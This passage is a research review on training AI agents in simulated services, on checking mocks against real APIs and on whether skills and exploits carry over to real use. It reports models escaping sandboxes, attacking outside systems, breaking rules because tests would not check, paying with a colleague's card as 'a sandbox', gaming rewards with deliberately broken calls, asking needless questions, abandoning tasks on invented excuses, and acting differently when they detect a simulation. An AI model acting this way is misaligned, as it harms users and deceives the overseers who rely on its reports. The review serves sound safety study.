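A program can generate test calls from the service's published specification, including calls that break each stated rule. In contract testing, a related method, developers write down particular requests and the responses they expect, and a tool such as Pact checks that the service still gives those responses. Running the same contracts against the mock takes little effort. But as Zhang points out, contracts cover only interactions that somebody anticipated, and a specification can't supply a test for a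 rule it omits.

A stateful fuzzer generates many random calls and learns which ones need results from others. If cancelling requires a booking number, it creates a booking first and uses the number it gets back. Mazhar and colleagues began by fuzzing the services' raw web interfaces, but some of the differences they found could never affect a developer using the official software libraries, which reject certain bad calls before sending them. For the same reason, developers should test an agent's mock through the tools the agent will actually use.

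Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a more targeted search. A language model reads the documentation and describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's possible states and the calls that move it between them. A program then derives sequences that each break exactly one rule, which makes the cause of a mismatch easy to locate, and the model repairs the emulator. Before any repair, the emulator's responses matched Amazon's on 11 of 12 test sequences, compared with 3 of 12 when the same model wrote the emulator's code directly. In an error that closely resembles the double cancellation, the directly written version reported success when asked to start a machine that was already running. The researchers say that the repair step brings significant improvements, but they give no figures for it.

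Checking a mock against logs of real use focuses the effort on common calls but leaves large gaps. In the ten projects, tests used only 43 of the 105 functions in Microsoft's storage services, and 22 of the 34 faulty functions were among the unused ones.

**The agent's training episodes** matter most, because training can turn a rare call into a common one. Suppose the mock lets the agent cancel a booking without giving a reason, while the real service requires one. At first the agent leaves out the reason in 1% of cancellations, but training reinforces this shortcut until the agent takes it in 60%. (The numbers are invented.) Logs from human staff would not reveal the problem, because staff always entered a reason. A random test might find it but would not show how common the mistake had become.

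This argument is based on how reinforcement learning works. None of these studies has tested it by replaying an agent's training episodes on a live service. *Firefly* does show how much an agent's calls can differ from those collected in advance. About a third of its agent's calls were not similar enough to any recording to get an answer, even though a strong model had explored the same tools beforehand.

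To check a mock service against the real one, developers can sample training episodes at regular intervals, restore each one's starting data in a test account on the real service, and repeat the agent's calls there. This costs very little for cloud storage. Mazhar and colleagues ran one project's tests 500 times, with more than 120,000 calls per run, for $74.50. Airlines are harder to check because a real booking costs money and takes a seat. If the airline offers a test system, that system is also an imitation and may differ from the live one.

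### When the real service changes

A mock that matches the real service now may not match it later. This is called drift, and developers can detect it by saving the real service's responses and repeating the same sequences on a schedule. If the service's new response differs from its old one, the service has probably changed. If the two responses agree with each other but not with the mock, the mock was wrong from the start.

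LocalStack checks Amazon's specifications for changes every week, but this misses changes in behaviour that the specifications don't describe. Tests against the live service can also catch those. Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes a cloud-software project with thousands of such tests. The developers add a test whenever the real cloud does something undocumented, and they now use the tests as the specification for a local emulator.

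If developers update the mock in the middle of training, the agent's success rate may fall because the environment has changed, even if the agent hasn't got worse. To tell whether a drop comes from the new mock or from the agent, they can run the same saved version of the agent on both versions of the mock.

### How often agent researchers do this

Few published studies compare the mock service an agent uses with the live one. The two clearest examples, both from 2026, involve benchmarks rather than training environments.

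Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mock versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services for *ClawsBench*. They recorded 169 requests and responses from real accounts and wrote 328 automatic tests to compare the mocks with them. The tests uncovered 11 recurring kinds of error, which they fixed. The most common was that the mock returned the complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. They also noted 65 surprising behaviours of the real services and published the date of each service's last recording, all within two weeks of the evaluation. However, the tests mainly compare the structure of responses, such as which fields are present and their types, so a mock could pass them and still accept a request that Gmail would refuse.

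In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested refusals. They sent valid and invalid calls to real applications and had a language model write mock code from the results. For Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars, they restored the same starting data and compared the mock with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. They ran the same comparison on a mock written from the documentation alone.

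| Real result | Mock built from documentation | Mock built from real calls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 successes | 13 wrongly refused | 2 wrongly refused |
| 25 failures | 8 wrongly accepted | 1 wrongly accepted |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |

This is good evidence that a model needs to see real responses, particularly failures, to write a faithful mock, but it covers only one application, with fewer than four interactions per tool on average.

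Other researchers rely on weaker checks. *SynthTools* (2025) checked some responses by hand and used a language model to judge thousands more. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) had a language model imitate 281 tools from a company's live system, guided by their real interfaces and records of past calls. This guidance should make the responses more realistic, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a training environment with imitations of web applications, at least lists its deliberate departures from the originals, such as removing logins and all outside network traffic. Zhang notes that two well-known emulators for agents, one of them used in training, were checked only for plausibility. Companies may test their mocks more thoroughly in private.

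Even an established emulator still needs to be checked against the real service. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) used the emulator LocalStack in place of Amazon's cloud to score programs that set up cloud systems, so any difference between the two can affect a model's score.

### A usable measure

A single agreement rate depends heavily on which calls the developer happened to test. A more useful figure weights each kind of call by how often the agent makes it:

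A = Σ_k w_k a_k

where w_k is the share of the agent's recent calls that are of kind k, and a_k is the share of tested calls of that kind on which the mock and the real service agree. Agreement means that the status, the normalised content and the resulting data all match. Liu and colleagues also scored responses and data in EnvSimBench, but against coded mocks, not real services.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, and the developer checks them all:

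| Kind of call | Calls | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | 800 | 99% |
| Create a booking | 150 | 96% |
| Cancel a booking | 50 | 70% |

The weighted agreement is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 97.1%. Overall agreement can be this high even when the mock handles failures badly, because failures are uncommon. For example, if the real service refused 30 of the 1,000 calls and the mock accepted 18 of those, the mock would be accepting 60% of the calls it should refuse.

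Developers should therefore report, beside the average, both the share of calls refused by the real service that the mock accepts and the share of calls accepted by the real service that the mock refuses. The first rate is 32% for the Lark mock built from documentation and 4% for the one built from real calls. Developers should also report how many refusals they tested, because one wrong acceptance in 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%.

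The weights need updating as the agent changes, and how often a function is used is an imperfect guide to what to fix first. Mazhar and colleagues calculated that repairing the five most-used faulty functions in Microsoft's storage services would cut the number of tests that called a faulty function by 63%, but the number with wrong results by only 10%, because many of those tests depended on several faulty functions at once. Repairing seven would have eliminated most of the wrong results. A rarely used function can also do the most damage, as when an agent issues a refund twice. Developers should therefore review each wrongly accepted payment or deletion, however small its weight.

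## Do agents become careless when their actions have no consequences?

In a simulation, an agent can delete data, spend money and write to strangers without harming anyone, and everything is reset before the next attempt. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that agents learn aggressive trial and error in such simulations, then carry it over to settings where errors can't be undone. The best evidence, from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests that rewards which ignore how an agent finishes a task contribute to reckless behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes having no consequences in training.

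### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent has to save a report to a shared drive that is full. It can delete an old folder at once, which always works, or first ask whether anyone needs the folder. Asking takes extra turns, and 4% of the attempts that ask run out of turns before saving the report. Somebody needs the folder in 10% of cases. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reward | Average if the agent deletes at once | Average if it asks first |
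|---|---|---|
| 1 for saving the report | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| The same, minus 0.2 for destroying a needed folder | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, minus 1 for destroying a needed folder | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Asking pays when

p × h > c

where p is the chance that the question prevents harm, h is the reward deducted for the harm, and c is the success lost by asking. Here h has to exceed 0.4. If the reward ignores the folder, h is 0 and asking never pays. If asking also costs nothing, training pushes neither way, and the agent keeps whatever habit it had.

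An agent can learn from a loss, whether simulated or real, only if the reward counts it, so resetting the drive is not in itself the problem. This matters because developers can't safely let agents learn from real damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats a sandbox as essential for agents that can take real actions, because reinforcement learning explores actions nobody anticipated and may repeat an irreversible one thousands of times.

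### Habit, belief or error

Careless behaviour in use has at least three possible explanations. Training may have reinforced it, the agent may take the situation for a test, or it may simply have made a mistake. ("Belief" here means what the agent states in its reasoning and acts on.)

| Explanation | If the agent gets clear evidence that the system is real | Which way its mistakes lean |
|---|---|---|
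| Habit from training | It carries on | Towards whatever earned reward |
| Belief that this is a test | It stops or takes more care | Towards finishing the task, when something suggests a test |
| Ordinary error | Little changes, unless the evidence corrects the mistake | No particular way, and some mistakes cost it the task |

A reinforced habit should also become more common during training, and less common once the reward accounts for the harm. The explanations can overlap, because training could also lead a model to believe it is in a simulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suspects that training mostly in simulations may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

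### What training experiments show

A clean test would be to train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and penalise only one of them for causing harm. The closest published experiment, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), instead tested a large model trained on 80 of the company's own environments where cheating could earn reward. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside organisations. Neither the model it started from nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree.

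This is good evidence that bad habits can spread from training to very different situations. But those environments rewarded cheating, whereas the shared drive merely fails to punish harm. The results also may not carry over to real systems, because another language model wrote all the tool responses in the simulations.

In a second comparison, Anthropic tested a remedy by training one branch of a partly trained Claude Mythos 5 with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. The researchers then measured "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence or rules in whatever way lets it continue. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the branch's average fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This score measures a model's excuses more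 directly than the harm it causes. Mythos 5's training also penalised unnecessary questions, so the added tasks may not account for the whole difference between the branch and the finished model.

Training records fit the shared-drive calculation more closely. A classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage, because the model recognised a constraint and made an excuse for breaking it. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the excuse was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In one, the model force-quit and restarted a program because the grading looked only at the final file, though it recognised that this was technically a violation. The excuse was that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5% of the flagged episodes.

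A separate search found that in about 0.025% of all Mythos 5 training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts as simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model justified paying with a colleague's card by saying "it's a sandbox anyway". Within the affected kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, which is evidence against training having steadily reinforced the behavior. However, the search counted only episodes in which the model stated the excuse, so training could have removed the comments and left the careless acts in place.

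### Reports on released models

Developers also describe reckless behaviour in the system cards and risk reports they publish about their models. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but said that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, as Claude Opus 4.6 had. One earlier example was searching for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then talked itself into doing it.

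Anthropic responded partly by repairing its training environments. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only once they were fixed. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

One test gives models tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that they can't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Newer models tried to cross the boundary less often. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Too much changed between these models to attribute the improvement to any one fix.

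### What the companies concluded from the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. In these tests, the model's task is to break into something, so the incidents are weak evidence about how a customer-service agent would behave. They are still relevant because both companies investigated the causes.

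OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting each other's goals. A training run that contributed to the main model involved reinforced complex cheating, including attempts to probe network and system settings, and such cheating became more common during the run. Both this and the persistence support the habit explanation, though the tasks made the persistence worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

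Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure and a false belief. The prompt said there was no internet access when there was, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this explanation in a later assessment, saying it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and it found no single root cause in training.

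The assessment tested the explanations by editing records of the incidents and letting the models continue from there. At one point in Mythos 5's run, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations acknowledging that possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. If it had gone ahead because it mistakenly believed the system wasn't real, it should have done so less often when the signs were stronger. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from going ahead, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of continuations.

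Claude Opus 4.7's case looks more like an unchecked, mistaken assumption about permission. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model engaged the target in 69% of continuations without that evidence and 67% with it. A notice forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction lowered it to zero.

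Momentum also affected whether Mythos 5 stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that asks permission at the start of a long task may therefore need to check again later.

Newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A simulation can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulated one.

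### Making harm count

The most direct remedy is to deduct reward for side effects, such as a deleted folder, an unnecessary payment or a message to the wrong person. The environment has to record each one when it happens, because an end-state check can miss damage that the agent later repairs. The environment can still reset between attempts, but within an attempt, an irreversible action should stay irreversible and its penalty should remain in the final score.

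It is difficult to teach agents to avoid rare harm this way. If somebody needs the folder in only 1% of cases, the deduction has to exceed 4 before asking gives a higher average score than not asking. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a larger deduction. If seven of eight attempts score 1 and the eighth destroys a needed folder, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the deduction is 0.5 or 50. An attempt that asks and runs out of turns also gets −2.65 if it is the only one in its group to fail, and with these numbers that happens four times as often, so training would still tend to discourage asking. Developers can make harm more common in training than in real use, or penalise agents for not checking, whether or not anyone needed the folder.

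An agent's explanations can mislead a language model that decides what counts as harm. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 50% when it couldn't. A judge of side effects should therefore probably see the actions and their results without the agent's justification.

### LOGIGEN's turn-level penalty

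Zeng and colleagues add only a turn's negative scores to its ordinary GRPO advantage:

A_(i,t) = A_i + min(r_t, 0)

where A_i is the ordinary advantage of attempt i, and r_t is turn t's change in progress towards the target data (from 0 to 1) or the fixed penalty for breaking a rule. Positive changes add nothing, so an agent can't earn extra by breaking something and repairing it.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel one trip and correct an address. The agent cancels the right trip, which brings progress to 0.5. It then cancels a second trip by mistake, which returns progress to 0. Finally it restores the second trip and corrects the address, so the attempt succeeds. The mistaken cancellation has r_t = −0.5, but its effect depends on the other attempts:

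| Successful attempts out of eight | Ordinary advantage of a success | Advantage of the mistaken cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.50 |

In the first row, training still reinforces the mistake, but only half as strongly. In the last row, the penalty provides a training signal where plain GRPO would provide none.

The formula also doesn't penalize an agent that cancels the wrong trip before doing anything useful, because progress can't fall below zero and r_t is therefore 0. Subtracting a separate penalty for every unwanted change would fix this. LOGIGEN's agents also have no delete function. Zeng and colleagues left it out to encourage status changes instead, so the agents get no practice in deciding whether to delete something permanently.

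Agents trained with the penalty completed more τ²-bench tasks than agents trained with plain GRPO, at both 8 and 32 billion parameters. The advantage in training reward was larger for the smaller model. These tests counted completed tasks, not harmful steps along the way, so they don't show that the agents became more careful.

### Confirmation, and agents that ask too often

An environment can also refuse an irreversible action until the user has agreed to it. For live use, *What Broke & Why* recommends human confirmation of risky actions and limits on what the agent may act on and how often. In training, the reward should also count refused attempts, as with a strict mock service, and check what the user agreed to, since a yes to "May I tidy up the drive?" isn't permission to delete a particular folder.

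Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a faulty test setup kept the task running. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model did a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

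Rewarding every question or refusal would make agents too cautious. A customer who has clearly asked to cancel one named trip gains nothing from a third request for confirmation. Anthropic faced this trade-off when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with early tasks that rewarded stopping. The other was trained without them and was also penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it despite its slightly worse alignment scores. The company now considers removing those tasks a mistake, and no longer thinks they did much to make the model lazy.

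An agent can also learn to give up because doing so earns reward. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model invented an excuse to abandon the task. Developers can pair each impossible task with a nearly identical one that the agent can finish, and each deletion that needs permission with one that the user has already approved. An agent that always stops or always asks would then lose reward on half the tasks, as long as needless questions reduce its reward.

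## Do skills and bad habits learned in simulation carry over to real users and services?

Skills learned with simulated users can help with real people, but how much they help depends on the simulator. In the best controlled study, people preferred an assistant to its untrained version when it had been trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages, but not when it had been trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator. Among services, web search is the clearest case of skills carrying over from simulation to real use.

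Very few studies have examined whether particular bad habits carry over to real users. An agent trained in simulation could serve real customers better overall and still use a phrase that worked only on simulated ones.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a three-billion-parameter chat assistant against different simulated users. They kept the starting model, judges, scoring instructions and training method (GRPO) the same, and built all the simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest simulator had a goal and instructions to act as a user. A second took its opening message from a real conversation, and a third added personas such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on 268,636 conversations from WildChat.

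They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
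| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of simulator matters to people, because nothing else differed. It doesn't show that role-playing is useless, because the first interval includes a small benefit and people never tried the assistants trained with the two improved role-players.

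Those assistants did take a second test, WildBench, in which they wrote the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations. Three language models that were not used in training checked each reply against a list of about 11 questions.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
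| Role-player with a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Personas closed about half the gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench may slightly favor the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's conversations also come from WildChat, though not from the part used for training.

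The benefit was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one trained with the plain role-player. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where Suh and colleagues suggest that success depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem.

Using a larger user simulator improved the trained assistant only if the simulator had learned from people. With the original persona role-playing model as the simulator, the assistant's win rate against its untrained version was 61.3%. Replacing that model with a newer one of 14 or 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 60.0% and 63.3%, neither significantly different from the original. With fine-tuned simulators, which had learned from people, the win rate was 67.9% at 7 billion parameters, 68.4% at 14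 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion.

The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real WildChat conversations. On WildBench it did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons between the two. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies. In full conversations with five different simulated users, the simulator-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, a modest gain from simulating the user. No human raters compared these two assistants.

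The study covers small models and open-ended conversation in English. The assistants had no tools, service rules or database. Suh and colleagues doubt that their simulator would work in τ-bench as it stands, because they fine-tuned it on casual chats and it handles long instructions poorly.

Role-playing worked better in an earlier experiment. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and the 201 people who tested it were more satisfied and finished sooner. Suh and colleagues based their study on this one, so the type of human test probably doesn't explain the difference. But CollabLLM started from a larger model, its reward didn't depend on a judge alone, and its role-player was told to copy the style of the user's earlier messages. Any of these could explain the better result.

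### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10, so three comparisons cost about $2,800 before any other expenses. A cross-simulator test needs no participants and can run at every stage of training.

The practice of testing a dialogue strategy on simulators it wasn't trained with goes back to 2005, when Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues published *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. At the time, researchers rarely tested learned strategies on real users, and nobody knew how much the choice of simulated user affected the strategies. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes the procedure, in which researchers train several strategies with each simulator, test every strategy with all the simulators, and average the results. In the 2005 experiments,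 a strategy learned with a good simulator still worked with poor ones. A strategy that works with every simulator was probably trained with a varied and realistic one, so it should also be more likely to work with real people.

According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), strategies overfitted to one simulator often failed with another simulator or with real people.

Suh and colleagues found the same asymmetry with language models. The table gives judges' scores out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please.

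| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, used only for testing | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

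The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest in every row. It led the one trained with the plain role-player by about ten points when either fine-tuned simulator played the user. The two were nearly tied when the plain role-player was the user, so a developer who tested only that way would have seen almost no difference.

The test ranked the trained assistants in the same order as people did, but it overstated how much training with the role-player had helped. With every simulator in the table, the assistant trained with the plain role-player led the untrained one by 12 to 20 points, whereas people had no preference between them. The assistant may have learned what the judges score highly, since the same judges were used in training and testing. The human study also covered only writing. Testing with a different simulated user doesn't reveal a flaw in something that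 stays the same, such as the judge.

### Training with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues ran a larger cross-simulator test, this time with agents that sometimes use tools. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent with their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, using the same GRPO procedure for 100 steps. Training used five of the settings that Qian and colleagues had built, including travel planning, persuasion and a version of τ-bench. The tests added three settings and used nine simulators that neither agent had encountered in training.

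With each of the nine simulators, the agent trained with MIMESIS-9B scored higher on average than the agent trained with GPT-5.5, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Their overall means were 29.5 and 26.1, compared with about 18.5 for the untrained agent. Training with GPT-5.5 produced roughly 70% as much improvement as training with MIMESIS-9B, even though GPT-5.5 was a much less faithful simulated user by Phan and colleagues' measures.

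The results for individual settings are less uniform:

- In customer service, the agent trained with MIMESIS-9B averaged 15.6 against 14.1. It did better with five simulators, equally well with two and worse with two.
- In IntentionGym, where the agent asks about a vague request, it did better with all nine. Neither agent had trained in this setting.
- In persuasion, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did worse than the untrained agent with all eight simulators that would play the part. (Claude Opus 5 refused.) The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B beat the untrained one with four of the eight.

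The persuasion result is surprising because both agents had practised persuasion in training. The agent may have learned arguments that work on GPT-5.5 and few others, or training on five settings at once may have somewhat reduced its skill at persuasion.

Phan and colleagues improved the agent further by using the simulated user's private thoughts. After each of the agent's replies, a coaching model reads the user's thought and next message and writes a short note on what the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent then rescores the original reply with the note in view. Each token receives the weight

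g = σ(5 × (log p_note − log p))

where p is the token's probability without the note, p_note is its probability with the note, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A token that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one it makes half as likely gets 0.03. Training reinforces tokens in proportion to their weights, in addition to the usual GRPO update. This raised the mean to 31.1, again with gains for all nine simulators. In use, the agent sees no notes or private thoughts.

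No people tested any of these agents, and agreement among nine simulators is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be. Five of the simulators are general assistants, which share many habits. MIMESIS-9B also learned from conversations and tasks collected by a project called OdysSim, and one of the nine, Osim-8B, appears to come from that project. Changing the simulated customer doesn't change the mock service, so an agent that has learned to make a booking the real airline would refuse can succeed with all nine.

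### From simulated search to Google

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with a simulated search engine and tested them with a real one. The agent answers a question by writing search queries and reading the results. In training, a language model receives each query, along with the question and its correct answer, and writes five short documents in place of search results. The researchers first fine-tuned this model on real search results labelled as useful or noisy, so that changing one word in the prompt makes it produce either kind.

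Training begins with mostly useful documents and adds more noise over time. The chance of noisy results at step i of m is

p_i = p_s + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (p_e − p_s)

where p_s and p_e are the chances at the start and end. If noise rises from 0% to 60%, for example, it has reached only 20% halfway through.

All the agents used Google in the test. These are average scores on seven sets of questions for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model:

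| Search engine in training | Correct answers with Google |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 8.8% |
| Prompted model, 3 billion parameters | 29.4% |
| Prompted model, 14 billion parameters | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, 3 billion parameters | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, 7 billion parameters | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, 14 billion parameters | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

Training with even the weakest simulator produced most of the improvement that training with Google did. For each of six starting models, agents trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher than agents trained with Google.

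The small advantage over Google probably comes from controlling the difficulty, not from greater realism. When Sun and colleagues fixed the chance of noise at 50% throughout, the Qwen agent scored 32.6%, about the same as with Google. Changing the training algorithm also moved the score by up to 1.8 points, at least as much as the advantage over Google. The main result, that skill transferred to the real search engine, doesn't depend on these small differences.

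Search is a favourable case for simulation because queries don't change stored data. The simulator also had the correct answers, as GTM did in its search experiment.

### From imitation tools to live services

Evidence of transfer is scarce for tasks in which an agent has to change stored data. Many studies use simulated tools for both training and testing. *PhGPO* (2026), for example, uses a large Qwen model to write the response to every tool call in both stages. Such a test can't show whether the agent would succeed with the real tools.

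Other studies did not test their agents on live services. Li and colleagues compared their emulated office tools with a "real" environment, which was OfficeBench's own software rather than a company's live calendar or email. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained an agent on disturbed tool calls, borrowing a method from robotics called domain randomisation. Roboticists vary conditions such as friction, lighting and sensor noise in simulation, so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the robot has already encountered. They then test the robot in the real world, but Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested their agent only on more simulated disturbances.

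Agents trained on cloned websites have done well on live ones, but none of the studies described here trained an agent to change records in a mock service and then measured its success on the live version of that service.

### Training on live users

Some companies avoid part of the gap between simulation and real use by training agents on interactions with their own customers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its agent Composer in simulated coding environments, then with real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The post is undated, but AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* discussed it in March 2026.

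In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' conversations with the current version of its model, converts their reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

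In a comparison of agent versions with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but the users were doing their own work, unlike the participants in any of the paid studies.

Cursor had already used live feedback to train Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes under similar use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

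Composer learned to hold back in a less useful way. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, even if the request was already clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they undo it, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question gets a higher reward however clear the request is. The share of replies with edits fell until Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward.

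A second exploit arose because Cursor discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Both exploits developed with real users and real software, so realistic responses alone don't prevent exploitation. Live training removes transition errors, because nobody has to guess what the user would say, but reward errors remain. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating easier to notice, since they complain when the agent doesn't help. But in both cases, users' reactions didn't stop the agent from learning the exploit, and the company had to find and correct it. If the agent issued refunds, customers would also bear the cost of its mistakes before the fix.

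### What happens to an exploit outside the simulator

A habit doesn't disappear just because it stops earning reward. Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed, and the agent will keep the habit unless something about the new situation changes its behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent learned to write, "Please restate your full request with every detail you have." With real customers, three things could happen:

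| Outcome | What the agent does | What a developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit persists | It still uses the phrase, and customers leave details out | The phrase is as common as in training, but works less often |
| The exploit disappears | Real messages look different, and it asks ordinary questions | The phrase is common in simulation and rare in use |
| It turns into another fault | Further training on customers' ratings discourages the phrase, and the agent hands difficult cases to staff instead | The phrase becomes rare, and handovers increase |

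There is a little evidence that habits persist. In Suh and colleagues' study, people often described the assistant trained with the plain role-player as stiff and heavy on bullet points, though some liked its polish and thoroughness. They described the untrained assistant as concise and direct. Training seems to have changed the assistant's style, and the new style carried over to conversations with real people but did not make them prefer the assistant. However, these are selected comments, and the style may have come from the judges' preferences rather than the simulated user.

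An exploit of the reward should persist even if the simulator is perfect. In early ZeroSearch experiments, agents learned to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Real search results would not have discouraged this. Sun and colleagues changed the reward so that it falls as unnecessary words are added. If the correct answer is two words long, giving only those words now earns 1, and a 20-word answer containing them earns 4/22, or about 0.18.

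An exploit learned in simulation could disappear in real use if the agent can tell the two apart. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer's training, says that the model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake. An agent that can do this could also behave well in simulation and badly in real use, which would make simulated tests harder to trust.

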